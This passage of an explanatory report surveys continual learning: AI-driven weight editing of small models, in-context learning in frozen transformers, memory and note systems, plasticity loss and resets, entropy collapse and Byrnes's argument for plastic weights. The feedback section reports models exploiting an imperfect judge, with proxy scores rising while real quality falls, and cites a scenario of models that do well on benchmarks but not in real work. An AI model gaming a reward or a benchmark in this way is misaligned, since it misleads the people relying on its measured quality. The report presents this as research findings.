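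The edited model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has about 800 million parameters and often repeated itself until it reached its output limit. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* that 85 of the model's first 96 test answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra could inspect the weights with Python and run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. It traced the repetition to a signal from two layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, to weaken that signal. The successful session lasted about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business outlet Инк.

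Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of math problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that reached the limit fell from 93% to 33%. The same approach raised the score of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely repeats itself, only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. The edit therefore seems to have removed an obstacle to using skills the model already had, without adding mathematical knowledge.

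Kundu obtained a similar improvement, from 6.7% to 58.1% with 50 batches, but Claude found a different solution. It made the model less likely to write "Wait" and more likely to end its reasoning. It also scaled down the scores the model uses to pick its next token. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the model picks the first 88% of the time. Halving the scores reduces this to 73%, which makes loops easier to escape. Scaling alone raised accuracy to 21–22%, about a third of the total gain. An operator could get the same effect as scaling by raising the sampling temperature, a standard setting, without editing any weights.

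These edits may not require a detailed understanding of the network. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an editor may find a useful change by searching. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) replaces the language model with a fixed algorithm that also edits weights without gradient descent. Kundu gave Claude the middle layers of small language models trained on Python, Japanese in Roman letters, or English, and Claude guessed English in all 15 attempts.

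Results on other language models are mixed. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested several models on up to 42 reading and editing tasks and concluded that they could write small control networks but could not yet repair language models. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) found that completed edits could match fine-tuning, partly because the editors used prior knowledge of the task. It concludes that direct editing makes changes easier to interpret but not more accurate.

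In all of these experiments, one model edited another. The networks that Astra edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. Without tools, Astra could reliably read networks with 353 weights but had more trouble with 3,457, according to a study cited in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026). To edit a model of its own size, it would probably need software to analyze the weights and tests to find out which changes helped.

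## How much can a system learn with frozen weights?

A system with frozen weights can pick up new facts, improve by trial and error, and carry lessons from one task to the next. In a November 2026 comparison, a language model improved more by rereading its past attempts than by updating its weights. Learning this way works less well when the useful lessons are hard to find or put into words.

A frozen network is a fixed function, but its input can include a record of past experience. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $c$ for the context and $x$ for a question, the answer is $f_\theta(c, x)$. Adding to $c$ can change the answer to every later question, much as changing the weights would. Similarly, a trend line in a spreadsheet can move when someone enters new data, even though the formula that produces it stays the same.

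### Gradient descent inside attention

Training can produce weights that carry out a learning procedure. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed this for linear attention, a simple kind of attention that leaves out the step that turns attention scores into shares adding up to 100%.

Suppose the context contains $N$ examples with inputs $x_i$ and correct outputs $y_i$, and the network has to predict the output for a new input $x$. One way is to fit a linear model $\hat y = Wx$, starting from $W = 0$ and taking one gradient step on half the average squared error. With learning rate $\eta$, the prediction is then

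$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

Linear attention can compute exactly this sum. It compares the new input with each example's input, multiplies the result by that example's output and adds up the products. The learning rate is part of the layer's frozen weights.

Suppose the context shows that 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 4, and the new input is 3. With a learning rate of 0.2, the layer predicts 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3, halfway to the correct answer of 6. It also subtracts its predictions for the two examples from their outputs, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. A second layer does the same with these errors, raising the prediction to 4.5, and a third raises it to 5.25. Ordinary gradient descent would give the same three predictions by changing $W$ to 1, 1.5 and 1.75.

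To find out whether training produces such layers, the researchers trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples. Its predictions were as accurate as those from one gradient step at the best learning rate, even on inputs from a wider range than in training. The trained weights closely matched those the researchers had worked out by hand, apart from a difference in scale. Networks with more layers did better than one plain gradient step per layer because they had also learned to correct for curvature.

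The network could also fit sine waves when ordinary layers were placed before the attention layer. These layers turned each input into features, and attention fitted a linear model to those features. In this account, training fixes the features, and the context changes only the linear fit.

Von Oswald and colleagues studied small networks on simple regression problems, and the match to gradient descent was less close with standard attention. They expect gradient descent to explain only part of in-context learning. Language models also have attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came after it. The study shows that a frozen network can contain a learning algorithm, but not that a chatbot learns from a prompt by gradient descent.

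### Learning by trial and error

Regression examples come with the right answers. A reinforcement learner has to discover them, and a frozen model can learn to do this too. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate the whole process by which another system improves:

1. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on thousands of tasks and recorded each learner's observations, actions and rewards, from its first clumsy attempts to its best ones.
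2. They trained a transformer to predict each next action $a_t$ from the current observation $o_t$ and the preceding history $h_{t-1}$, by minimizing $-\sum_t \log P_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t)$.
3. They froze the transformer and gave it new tasks with an empty context, which filled up with its own actions and their results.

The recorded learners kept improving, so the transformer had to account for that improvement to predict their next actions accurately. In a new task, it therefore tends to do slightly better than the earlier attempts in its context. The better attempt is then added to the context, and the process repeats.

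In one test, an agent had 20 steps per attempt to find an invisible goal in a 9 × 9 room, starting each time from the middle. The frozen model explored the room at first and later used its earlier attempts to locate the goal. In a harder version, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The training data covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of key and door locations, but the model became nearly optimal on combinations that were mostly new to it. A model trained only on expert behaviour failed to learn in most of the tests, because its training data contained no examples of improvement.

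The frozen model needed less experience than the algorithm it imitated. The algorithm ran many copies of the agent in parallel, while the model learned to improve from a single stream of experience. Training the model on only one in ten recorded episodes also taught it to improve faster than the original algorithm, though the algorithm still reached slightly higher final scores.

The model needed a context of two to four episodes to become nearly optimal. An episode in the room with the key and door lasts 50 steps, so the context had to hold at most 200 steps. If an episode lasted 10,000 steps, the context would need to hold 20,000 to 40,000. Laskin and colleagues call this the main limitation, since most environments of interest have long episodes. The context also kept only the most recent steps, so older experience was lost.

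The method still required weight updates, but they happened earlier, when thousands of learners and then the transformer were trained. Most of the new tasks also closely resembled the old ones. Whether a frozen model could imitate months or years of learning is a separate dispute.

### Notes, retrieval and skill files

External memory lets a system keep experience that no longer fits in its context. In the simplest design, the model writes notes and rereads them at every step. *Continuous Context Management* (2026) describes an agent that sees only the task, its current notes and the result of its last action. The agent then rewrites the notes and chooses its next action. It cannot look back at earlier steps, so it permanently loses anything it leaves out of its notes.

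Retrieving only the notes that seem relevant allows a much larger memory and saves a lot of reading. Suppose each task adds 1,000 tokens of notes. A model that rereads all its notes before every task will have read about 500 million tokens of notes after 1,000 tasks. If it instead retrieves at most 5,000 tokens each time, it will have read at most 5 million. GraphMemory, introduced in *Decoupling Memory from Context*, stores strategies as a network of linked notes and retrieves only the part related to the current question.

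Skill files contain instructions for a type of task, such as repairing a certain kind of programming error. The files can interfere with each other, much as weight updates do. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested an agent on 12 rounds of code repair and found that a skill learned from one family of problems could make the agent worse at others. Retrieving only skills from the same family raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816.

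In a further test with 27 random task orders, sorting the skills by family improved performance by 0.063 over a shared memory and by 0.055 over no learning. An agent that used all its skills for every task therefore did slightly worse than one that learned none. The researchers had tested each skill before storing it, so the skills were probably sound, and the harm came from using them on the wrong tasks.

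### The "Prosaic Continual Learning" argument

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay from early 2026, argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model would write short memories, such as a company's preferred language, that would always stay in its context. It would also write detailed documentation of what it did and learned, and store this on disk for later copies of the model to consult.

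The essay uses made-up numbers to illustrate how long a model could keep adding memories to its context window before running out of room. If the window holds 1 million tokens and a task needs 500,000, the other 500,000 are free for memories. Ten tasks a day, with 1,000 tokens of memories each, would fill that space in 50 days. By then, the developer might have released a better model with a longer context window, which could take over the notes and compress them. At only 1,000 tokens of memories a day, the space would last 500 days.

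Humans can hold only a few things in mind at once, so they have to store most of what they know in long-term memory. A model that can keep hundreds of thousands of words in its context has less need to store what it learns in its weights. A day's work also provides very little data for fine-tuning, but a model can use a fact in its context right away.

The essay attributes today's poor results mainly to the difficulty of writing good notes. A model has to work out what a fresh copy of itself would not know, and then say it briefly. Developers could train this skill by having one copy write notes and rewarding it for how well another copy does with them. Most of the second copy's tasks would resemble the first copy's, but some would be unrelated, so that models learn when to ignore their notes. The author had not tested this proposal.

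The argument still relies on weight updates, because the author accepts that a model would become more intelligent only when its developer trained the next version. On this view, weights don't need to change during use as long as developers keep releasing better models. But developers usually can't train on a company's private notes, so what a model learned at that company would have to stay in text indefinitely, even as new versions came out.

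### Skills that are hard to write down

Several commenters objected that notes cannot teach every skill. A language model can learn the rules of chess from its context, but one commenter did not expect it to match the best human players that way, even with plenty of games to study. The same might be true of a new scientific theory that a researcher has to use fluently instead of looking it up. Another commenter contrasted notes with expertise, which a person can use without recalling each fact separately.

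The author replied that a model could write down its mistakes in a game, work out why it made them and play better next time. Neither side cited an experiment. The internal record that a transformer keeps of a long context can hold a great deal of information, so storage space is probably not the obstacle. The commenter argued that nobody knows how to turn experience into a record that contains a difficult skill.

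*Cortex* (2026) offers a way to test such claims by measuring the context gap, the difference in a model's performance with and without some helpful text. If a model answers 30% of questions correctly by itself and 80% with a manual in its context, it can use the information but doesn't remember it once the manual is gone. If the manual raises its score only to 31%, a better memory for the manual wouldn't help, and the model may lack the ability to use it. For chess, researchers could give a model increasingly detailed notes and see where its playing strength stops rising.

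### Problems with long contexts and memory systems

Even information that is easy to write down can get lost. Letta's *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025) warns that a model's reasoning worsens before its context window is full, and that summaries can drop important details without warning. Letta sells memory software for agents and generally favours text over weight updates, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate these problems. In a later post, Letta added that models use context very well but don't reliably write notes that remain useful, so a long-running agent's memory can deteriorate.

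Retrieval also depends on knowing what to look for. Suppose an agent notes that one supplier writes dates with the month first. If someone later asks why a payment was late, a search for notes about late payments may miss this one, even though it could contain the explanation.

More elaborate memory has not reliably helped. *Continual Learning Bench* tested frontier models and found that keeping past experience in the context worked better than dedicated memory systems. Agents often drew overly specific lessons from what they had just seen or failed to apply earlier knowledge to a new case, which suggests that choosing the right lesson can be as hard as storing it.

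Text memory can also make a model worse at things it already knew. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested several methods on changing Wikipedia facts, and the prompt-writing method GEPA learned the changed facts best. But its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 after the first update to 0.26 after the third. GEPA chose its prompts by how well they worked on changed facts, so prompts that hurt performance on the rest weren't penalized. These scores come from the original version of the test, which included noisy categories of changes that another version filtered out. In the test with company reports, a written playbook helped the model with past years but not with future ones.

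### Memory and weight updates on the same tasks

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, 109 tasks in four environments. It had to fix bugs in one software project, organize files and payments in simulated apps, take measurements in a simulated laboratory, and correct queries to one database. The model worked through each environment's tasks in five different orders. It attempted each task 16 times before learning anything from it, so a higher score meant that earlier tasks had helped.

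To let the model learn from its own attempts, the researchers either copied past attempts and their results into its context or used them to train a low-rank adapter. They trained the adapter with either reinforcement learning or self-distillation, in which the model learns to imitate the answers it gives when it can see extra feedback. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts. The two rows with past attempts in context use the method with the best average, which kept successful attempts until the space was full and then added no more.

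| Method | Software bugs | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Past attempts in context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Past attempts and reinforcement learning | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

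Putting past attempts in the context raised the average by 20.6 percentage points, while reinforcement learning alone raised it by 8.2. Using both added 2.2 points over past attempts alone, which is not much larger than the standard errors of the two averages (1.0 and 1.3). Reinforcement learning did about as well as past attempts on the database tasks. There were 44 of these, twice as many as in the other environments, so weight updates may become more competitive with more experience.

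The two methods also changed the model's behaviour differently. With past attempts in its context, the model spent less time looking up things it had already seen, such as how an app works, but it also skipped checks that the new task required. In one task, it had to split a $119 electricity bill between four people. With past attempts alone, it asked each roommate for $31.25 in one run and finished without checking. After reinforcement learning as well, it worked out the correct $29.75 and read the requests back before finishing. It succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts without reinforcement learning and in all 16 with it.

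Adding reinforcement learning generally made such checks more common without bringing back the unnecessary lookups. Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that they haven't shown the checks caused the higher scores. A written reminder to check every answer might have worked as well, but they tested only copies of past attempts, without summaries, notes or retrieval. They also used one fairly small model and short series of tasks.

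Other comparisons they cite conflict. In one, improving the prompt worked better than reinforcement learning, but in another, which used adversarial instructions, weight updates worked better than in-context learning. The similarity of the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Within each of Mirtaheri and colleagues' environments, all the tasks used the same software or data, so a past attempt was often directly useful. Text-based methods did worse in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, where the model moved from tool use to finance and then to biology. Experiments with WHALE, a method that alternates between improving the software around a model and fine-tuning the model, also showed that the limiting factor depends on the domain.

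### Reading, editing and undoing what a system learned

Storing lessons as text has practical advantages even where it doesn't give the highest scores. An operator can read and correct the text, compare two versions, delete a note or restore an earlier copy. If a customer service agent starts quoting the wrong refund period, someone can search its notes for the mistake and correct it. An operator could also restore a saved copy of a model's weights, which is easy with a small adapter, but this would undo everything the model had learned since. Removing one lesson from the weights while keeping the others is much harder.

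Notes can also move to a different model. Letta points out that this lets a company keep its agent's memory when it changes providers or upgrades its model. If the company had fine-tuned the old model instead, it would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new one. The company can also copy the notes to other agents or test a change on one copy first.

Some supporters of text memory still want to update weights occasionally. *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) proposes that new experience should first enter the context, then a long-term memory, where the system can refine it, and finally the weights through infrequent training. Letta suggests a similar path for notes that have proved useful. A lesson stored in the weights no longer takes up space in the context, but it is harder to inspect or remove, so it makes sense to test it as text first.

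## Would more plasticity let a system keep improving?

Restoring plasticity has helped game-playing agents and simulated robots learn more from the same amount of experience. But a plastic system can still stop improving if it lacks reliable feedback, new data or spare capacity in its weights. Language models in long reinforcement learning runs can also stall because they stop producing varied answers. This stall resembles a loss of plasticity but has a different cause.

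### More updates from the same experience

A robot gathers experience slowly, so it makes sense to train on the same experience several times. The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per step in the environment. Raising it helps only up to a point. In *AltNet* (2025), SAC, a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots, improved as the ratio rose from 1 to 8 but did much worse at 32.

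In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier* (2023), D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues attributed such failures to lost plasticity. They argued that a high replay ratio uses up a network's ability to learn before the agent has collected enough data. They reset the networks more often at higher ratios but kept the stored experience, which let them use about ten times as many updates as usual and improved the results considerably.

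Their Atari agent, SR-SPR, adds resets to an earlier agent called SPR. The table shows scores on Atari 100k, which gives an agent about two hours of play in each of 26 games. A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches a human tester after about two hours of practice. The scores leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs.

| Agent | Replay ratio | Score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
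| SPR | 2 | 0.337 | 6 |
| SR-SPR | 16 | 0.631 | 9 |
| BBF | 8 | 1.045 | 12 |

In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) built BBF from SR-SPR. Resets were important to BBF's success, but it also had a much larger network, stronger weight decay and a different way of estimating future rewards. BBF scored about 0.45 higher than SR-SPR at every replay ratio they compared. When they enlarged SR-SPR's network without the other changes, its performance collapsed.

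Schwarzer and colleagues also trained the agents for ten times as long, at a replay ratio of 2. SPR and SR-SPR both stagnated, and SR-SPR's advantage had faded by a million steps. In that test, resets sped up early learning but didn't raise the agent's final performance. BBF stayed ahead, and after a million steps it matched Rainbow's performance after 20 million.

### Predictions that grow out of control

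Later work found that lost plasticity was only part of the problem. SAC trains a network, the critic, to predict the total future reward of an action. The critic's training target is the reward just received plus its own prediction for the next step. If the critic overestimates an action the agent has never tried, the error enters these targets and can spread to other predictions.

*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) repeated Nikishin and colleagues' test of training an agent heavily on its first few experiences. Rewards lay between 0 and 1, and each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 1%, so no correct prediction could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The critic's predictions grew far beyond that. They were wrong even for experiences in the training data, which an overfitted network should have predicted well.

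The agent could still recover, though it took longer after more early training. This differs from Nikishin and colleagues' result, but Hussing and colleagues used an easier task and ten times as many initial experiences. They then rescaled the critic's last hidden layer so that its activations $x$ always formed a vector of length 1:

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

Only the output layer now set the size of the predictions. With eight updates per step and no resets, this method did about as well as using resets with 32 updates per step.

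Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, tried to separate the two problems in 612 training runs. As a deliberate stress test, they used very wide critics without normalization. On a simulated running task called HalfCheetah, more than three quarters of the critic's units went dormant, yet the agent kept improving and the critic's predictions never exploded. On two other tasks, some runs failed because their predictions exploded. Comparing how much the predictions grew early in training correctly distinguished a failing run from a surviving one 78% of the time on one task and 98% on the other. Comparing the share of dormant units did no better than chance.

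Resets still helped the HalfCheetah agents, raising their final performance in all six paired comparisons. So dormancy didn't stop the agents from learning, but it may have slowed them. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that lost plasticity usually causes gradual declines, while unstable predictions cause sudden failures. A reset can correct both problems, so an improvement after a reset doesn't prove that the network had lost plasticity.

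Resets also have a drawback. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023) found that performance could collapse after each one, which would be a serious problem for a robot at work. *FIRE* (2026) reports that a gentler way of reinitializing the weights performed as well as full resets or better. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes an alternative to resets, a combination of batch and weight normalization that worked reliably with up to five updates per step.

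### When a model stops trying different answers

Reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely, so a language model may come to rely on a few approaches. Researchers track this with entropy $H$, described earlier for attention heads and applied here to the model's choices. Four equally likely approaches have an entropy of 1.39. If one approach has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. A fall to near zero early in training is called entropy collapse.

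When a system tries fewer approaches, all its attempts at a problem are more likely to fail, which leaves no success to reinforce. If each attempt has a 1% chance of using a successful approach, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts uses it is about 15%. If the chance per attempt falls to 0.01%, the chance across 16 attempts falls to 0.16%.

Entropy collapse resembles a loss of plasticity because training continues without improvement, but the weights may still be able to learn. If shown correct solutions, a model with collapsed entropy could learn from them normally, while one that had lost plasticity would learn them more slowly than a fresh model. The Vietnamese probe that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used can detect only lost plasticity, because the text always supplies the correct next word.

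Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that performance $R$ rose as entropy fell, following the formula

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. Suppose $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.7. At an entropy of 0.5, the model would solve about 37% of problems. At zero entropy it would solve 50%, and the formula allows no further gain. But this ceiling applies only to ordinary training. When the researchers restricted updates to the small share of tokens that reduced entropy most, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 6.4 points higher on average than with the standard method.

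### Longer reinforcement learning runs

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia tested much longer training in *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in areas such as mathematics, programming and logic. To keep the model's answers varied, they sampled less predictable text and allowed larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. They also penalized it for moving too far from a reference copy. When progress slowed, they replaced the reference with a recent version of the model and reset the optimizer.

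The model improved by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and 55 in logic puzzles, where it had started close to zero. Changing the reference copy looks like the resets in game-playing agents, but it didn't alter the model's weights. It mainly loosened a penalty that had been limiting the model's improvement. Resetting the optimizer may have helped by discarding outdated averages. The overall gain therefore doesn't show how much plasticity the model had lost, if any.

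A follow-up study, *BroRL* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), started from a model that had stopped improving after about 3,000 steps of this training. When the researchers increased the number of attempts per problem to 512, the model began to improve again. With that many attempts, an approach the model takes 1% of the time almost always appears at least once. A lack of useful attempts seems to have caused the plateau, since the same weights could still learn when the model explored more.

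Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new skills or makes existing ones more reliable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when both had only a few attempts, but the original models overtook them when both had many. *ProRL* reports that longer training solved some problems that the original model failed however many attempts it had. The benefit was smaller where the original model was already strong.

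A lack of successful attempts may also explain why Tiwari and colleagues' model failed to learn claim checking after mathematics. Fine-tuning that model on correct examples of claim checking would help show whether it had lost plasticity instead.

### The quality of feedback

More plasticity can make a system worse if its feedback is wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained language models to score well with an imperfect judge and used a second, more reliable judge to measure real quality. The imperfect judge's scores kept rising, but real quality eventually fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the change in real quality was approximately

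$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, quality peaks at $d \approx 2.7$ and returns to its starting level at $d \approx 7.4$. A network that stayed perfectly plastic would learn the judge's mistakes more thoroughly.

Feedback also becomes less reliable as problems get harder. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If a model solves 60% of problems, about 93% of the accepted solutions are correct. If it moves on to problems it solves only 5% of the time, only 33% of the accepted solutions are correct. Most of the examples it learns from are then wrong, even though the checker's error rates haven't changed.

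John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now at Thinking Machines, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that weak judgment holds models back, as does their inability to check their own work well enough. Beren Millidge, a co-author of the language model study on plasticity loss, described a scenario he considers unlikely, in which AI has not transformed the world by 2036. In it, models do well on any task people turn into a benchmark but not in real work, and continual learning remains unsolved.

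### New data and exploration

Training repeatedly on the same data can extract more of the information it contains, but it cannot add information the data lacks. For example, suppose a robot has tried a grip 100 times and succeeded in half the attempts. Its estimate of the grip's success rate has a standard error of five percentage points. Rereading the results won't reduce that error. Reducing it to half a point would take about 10,000 attempts in total.

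Computation can replace some experience. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) finds that agents can reach the same performance with less data and more computation, or the reverse, and that the replay ratio controls this exchange. But the agent must first have encountered the relevant situations. In Private Eye, an Atari game with few rewards, BBF scored 40.5 points, compared with 24.9 for random play and 69,571 for the human tester. In Breakout, where rewards are frequent, BBF scored 371 and the human only 30.5. Resets let BBF learn quickly from the rewards it found, but did not guide its search for others.

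### How much the weights can hold

A network with a fixed number of weights can store only a limited amount of information. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models on artificial biographies and estimated that they can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. By this estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes.

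Specifying a date of birth within a 200-year period takes about 16 bits, because there are about 73,000 possible days. The model could therefore store about a billion dates of birth if it already knew the people's names. A system that learned a million such facts a day would fill that capacity in about three years, or sooner, because much of it would already hold knowledge from pretraining. It would then have to forget something, grow or keep new facts elsewhere.

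The models had to see each fact about 1,000 times during training to store two bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored about one bit per parameter. A deployed system might see a fact only once, so it would have to rehearse the fact or store less. But facts often follow patterns, and a rule that explains a thousand facts takes much less space than a list of them. The limit on storing facts therefore doesn't directly limit how skilled a system can become.

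### Learning from its own output

A system short of data could generate its own, but small errors can accumulate. Suppose a model learns the average and spread of people's heights from 100 measurements. It then generates 100 heights for a new model to learn from, and the process repeats. Each time, the usual estimate of the variance is on average 1% too low, because a sample tends to lie closer to its own average than to the true one. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the original. Very short and very tall people have nearly disappeared from the data, even though every model learned its examples properly.

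*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar decline in language models. Each model trained on text from the previous one, and the models became worse at predicting real text. Keeping 10% of the original data greatly reduced the damage. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that avoided the collapse by keeping all the original data and adding generated data to it. A system's own output can also be useful training data if there is a reliable way to check it. A chess program can improve by playing against itself because the rules determine the result of each game.

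### Separate weights for each user

Low-rank adapters would reduce the storage needed to keep separate weights for each user, but they hold less knowledge than full copies. An adapter with 40 million weights takes up 80 megabytes at two bytes per weight, so a million users would need 80 terabytes. At two bits of knowledge per weight, each adapter could store at most 10 megabytes of knowledge from its user. A larger adapter would hold more but need more storage and take longer to load and train.

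Users also don't benefit from what another user's copy learns. Sharing updates between users would solve this, but the shared weights would then have to suit people with conflicting needs. For example, two companies may use the same abbreviation for different products.

### Being shaped by the world and shaping it

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, David Abel and colleagues describe how a system's ability to learn from its surroundings can conflict with its ability to control them. They define plasticity as how much information flows from an agent's observations to its later actions, and empowerment as how much flows from its actions to its later observations. An agent that always does the same thing has no plasticity, and an agent whose actions never affect what it observes has no empowerment.

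An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa, because the agent's observations come from the environment. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, each player is the other's environment. If Alice has more chips, she can make more kinds of bets, which gives her more power to influence Bob and gives him more to respond to.

If $\mathfrak{P}$ is the agent's plasticity and $\mathfrak{E}$ its empowerment, both measured from step $a$ to step $b$, they satisfy

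$$\mathfrak{E} + \mathfrak{P} \le (b-a)\,\min\{\log|\mathcal{O}|,\ \log|\mathcal{A}|\}$$

where $|\mathcal{O}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of possible observations and actions. With two of each and $b-a = 10$, the limit is 10 bits. If the observations contribute 7 bits to the agent's actions, its actions can contribute at most 3 bits to its observations.

The paper illustrates this with a mouse that moves along a row of rooms, each with a light and a switch. At one end, the light changes at random, so the mouse can react to it but not control it. At the other end, the switch fully controls the light, so the mouse sees only changes that it caused. Because the limit applies to a single period, the mouse can spend some time learning and some time in control. An agent far below the limit can also increase both at once.

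The definition concerns behaviour, so a language model with frozen weights counts as plastic if its answers depend on what it reads. The result therefore doesn't mean that more plastic weights make a system less capable. The definition also gives an agent zero plasticity in any fully predictable environment, even if it learns to escape from a maze, because its own actions determine everything it sees. Abel and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much observations influence an agent's memory or weights, which would be closer to what the experiments on lost plasticity measure.

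## Does superhuman learning require plastic weights?

Neural networks with superhuman skills acquired them through weight updates, but most of those updates happened before anyone used the network. Researchers disagree about whether a frozen model could keep learning for years and develop fields of knowledge absent from its training data. The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't settle this, because the public accounts don't reveal whether any weights changed during the work.

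### How AlphaZero became superhuman

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go without studying human games. It started with random weights and played against itself. For each position, its network gave a probability $p_a$ to every move $a$ and predicted the result as a number $v$. A search then looked ahead from the position and produced better probabilities, $\pi_a$. When the game ended with the result $z$ (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training changed the weights to lower

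$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 10% and the search raises this to 60%. The update moves the network's own estimate towards 60%, so the next search starts from a better guess and can spend its time looking further ahead. With frozen weights, the search would have to find the same improvement again each time the position came up, and could not build on it.

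AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips. Its weights were frozen when it played Stockfish in a match, so superhuman performance doesn't require plastic weights. AlphaZero did update its weights to reach that level, however. It learned faster than any human, but not more efficiently, since it played tens of millions of games against itself.

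AlphaZero shows that weight updates can produce superhuman learning in a game with clear rules, but it doesn't show that nothing else could.

### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that in practice "real" continual learning requires weights that keep changing. By this he means the kind of learning AlphaZero does over a million games, or a person does over 20 years in a new career. Such a learner acquires new ways of thinking as well as new facts, builds on what it has already learned, and can discover things no one has shown it.

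He imagines a transformer that trains by watching another network learn the Atari game Breakout from scratch. Its developers then freeze the transformer and ask it to imitate the learner. Byrnes expects it to play as well as the learner did at any stage it observed, but not to go on improving for another 10 million moves. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The original learner improves by changing its weights over millions of steps, and later changes build on earlier ones.
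2. The frozen transformer has to reproduce the effect of those changes in its activations alone.
3. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one pass through it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence.
4. Training will not find weights that run a different large learning algorithm inside the transformer. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, including the learner's, but a real one can't.
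5. Writing out its reasoning doesn't help the transformer, because the same frozen weights have to make sense of the text each time they produce a token.

He concludes that the only practical way to get the result of millions of updates is to run software that makes them.

Byrnes accepts that a frozen model can imitate a little learning, and cites von Oswald and colleagues' work on gradient descent inside attention. He also thinks a language model can imitate a person who has just spent a month on introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics that its training data cover. But he says it can't imitate how someone changes over years of building a field that the data don't cover. He warns readers not to infer that language models are unintelligent or could never become superintelligent.

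His stronger claim is that no context window, however long, can replace weight updates for inventing whole fields. He imagines a group of human geniuses sealed inside a virtual world for the equivalent of 100 years. In his view, they would emerge with new sciences and schools of philosophy, but language models with frozen weights would not, even with unlimited notes.

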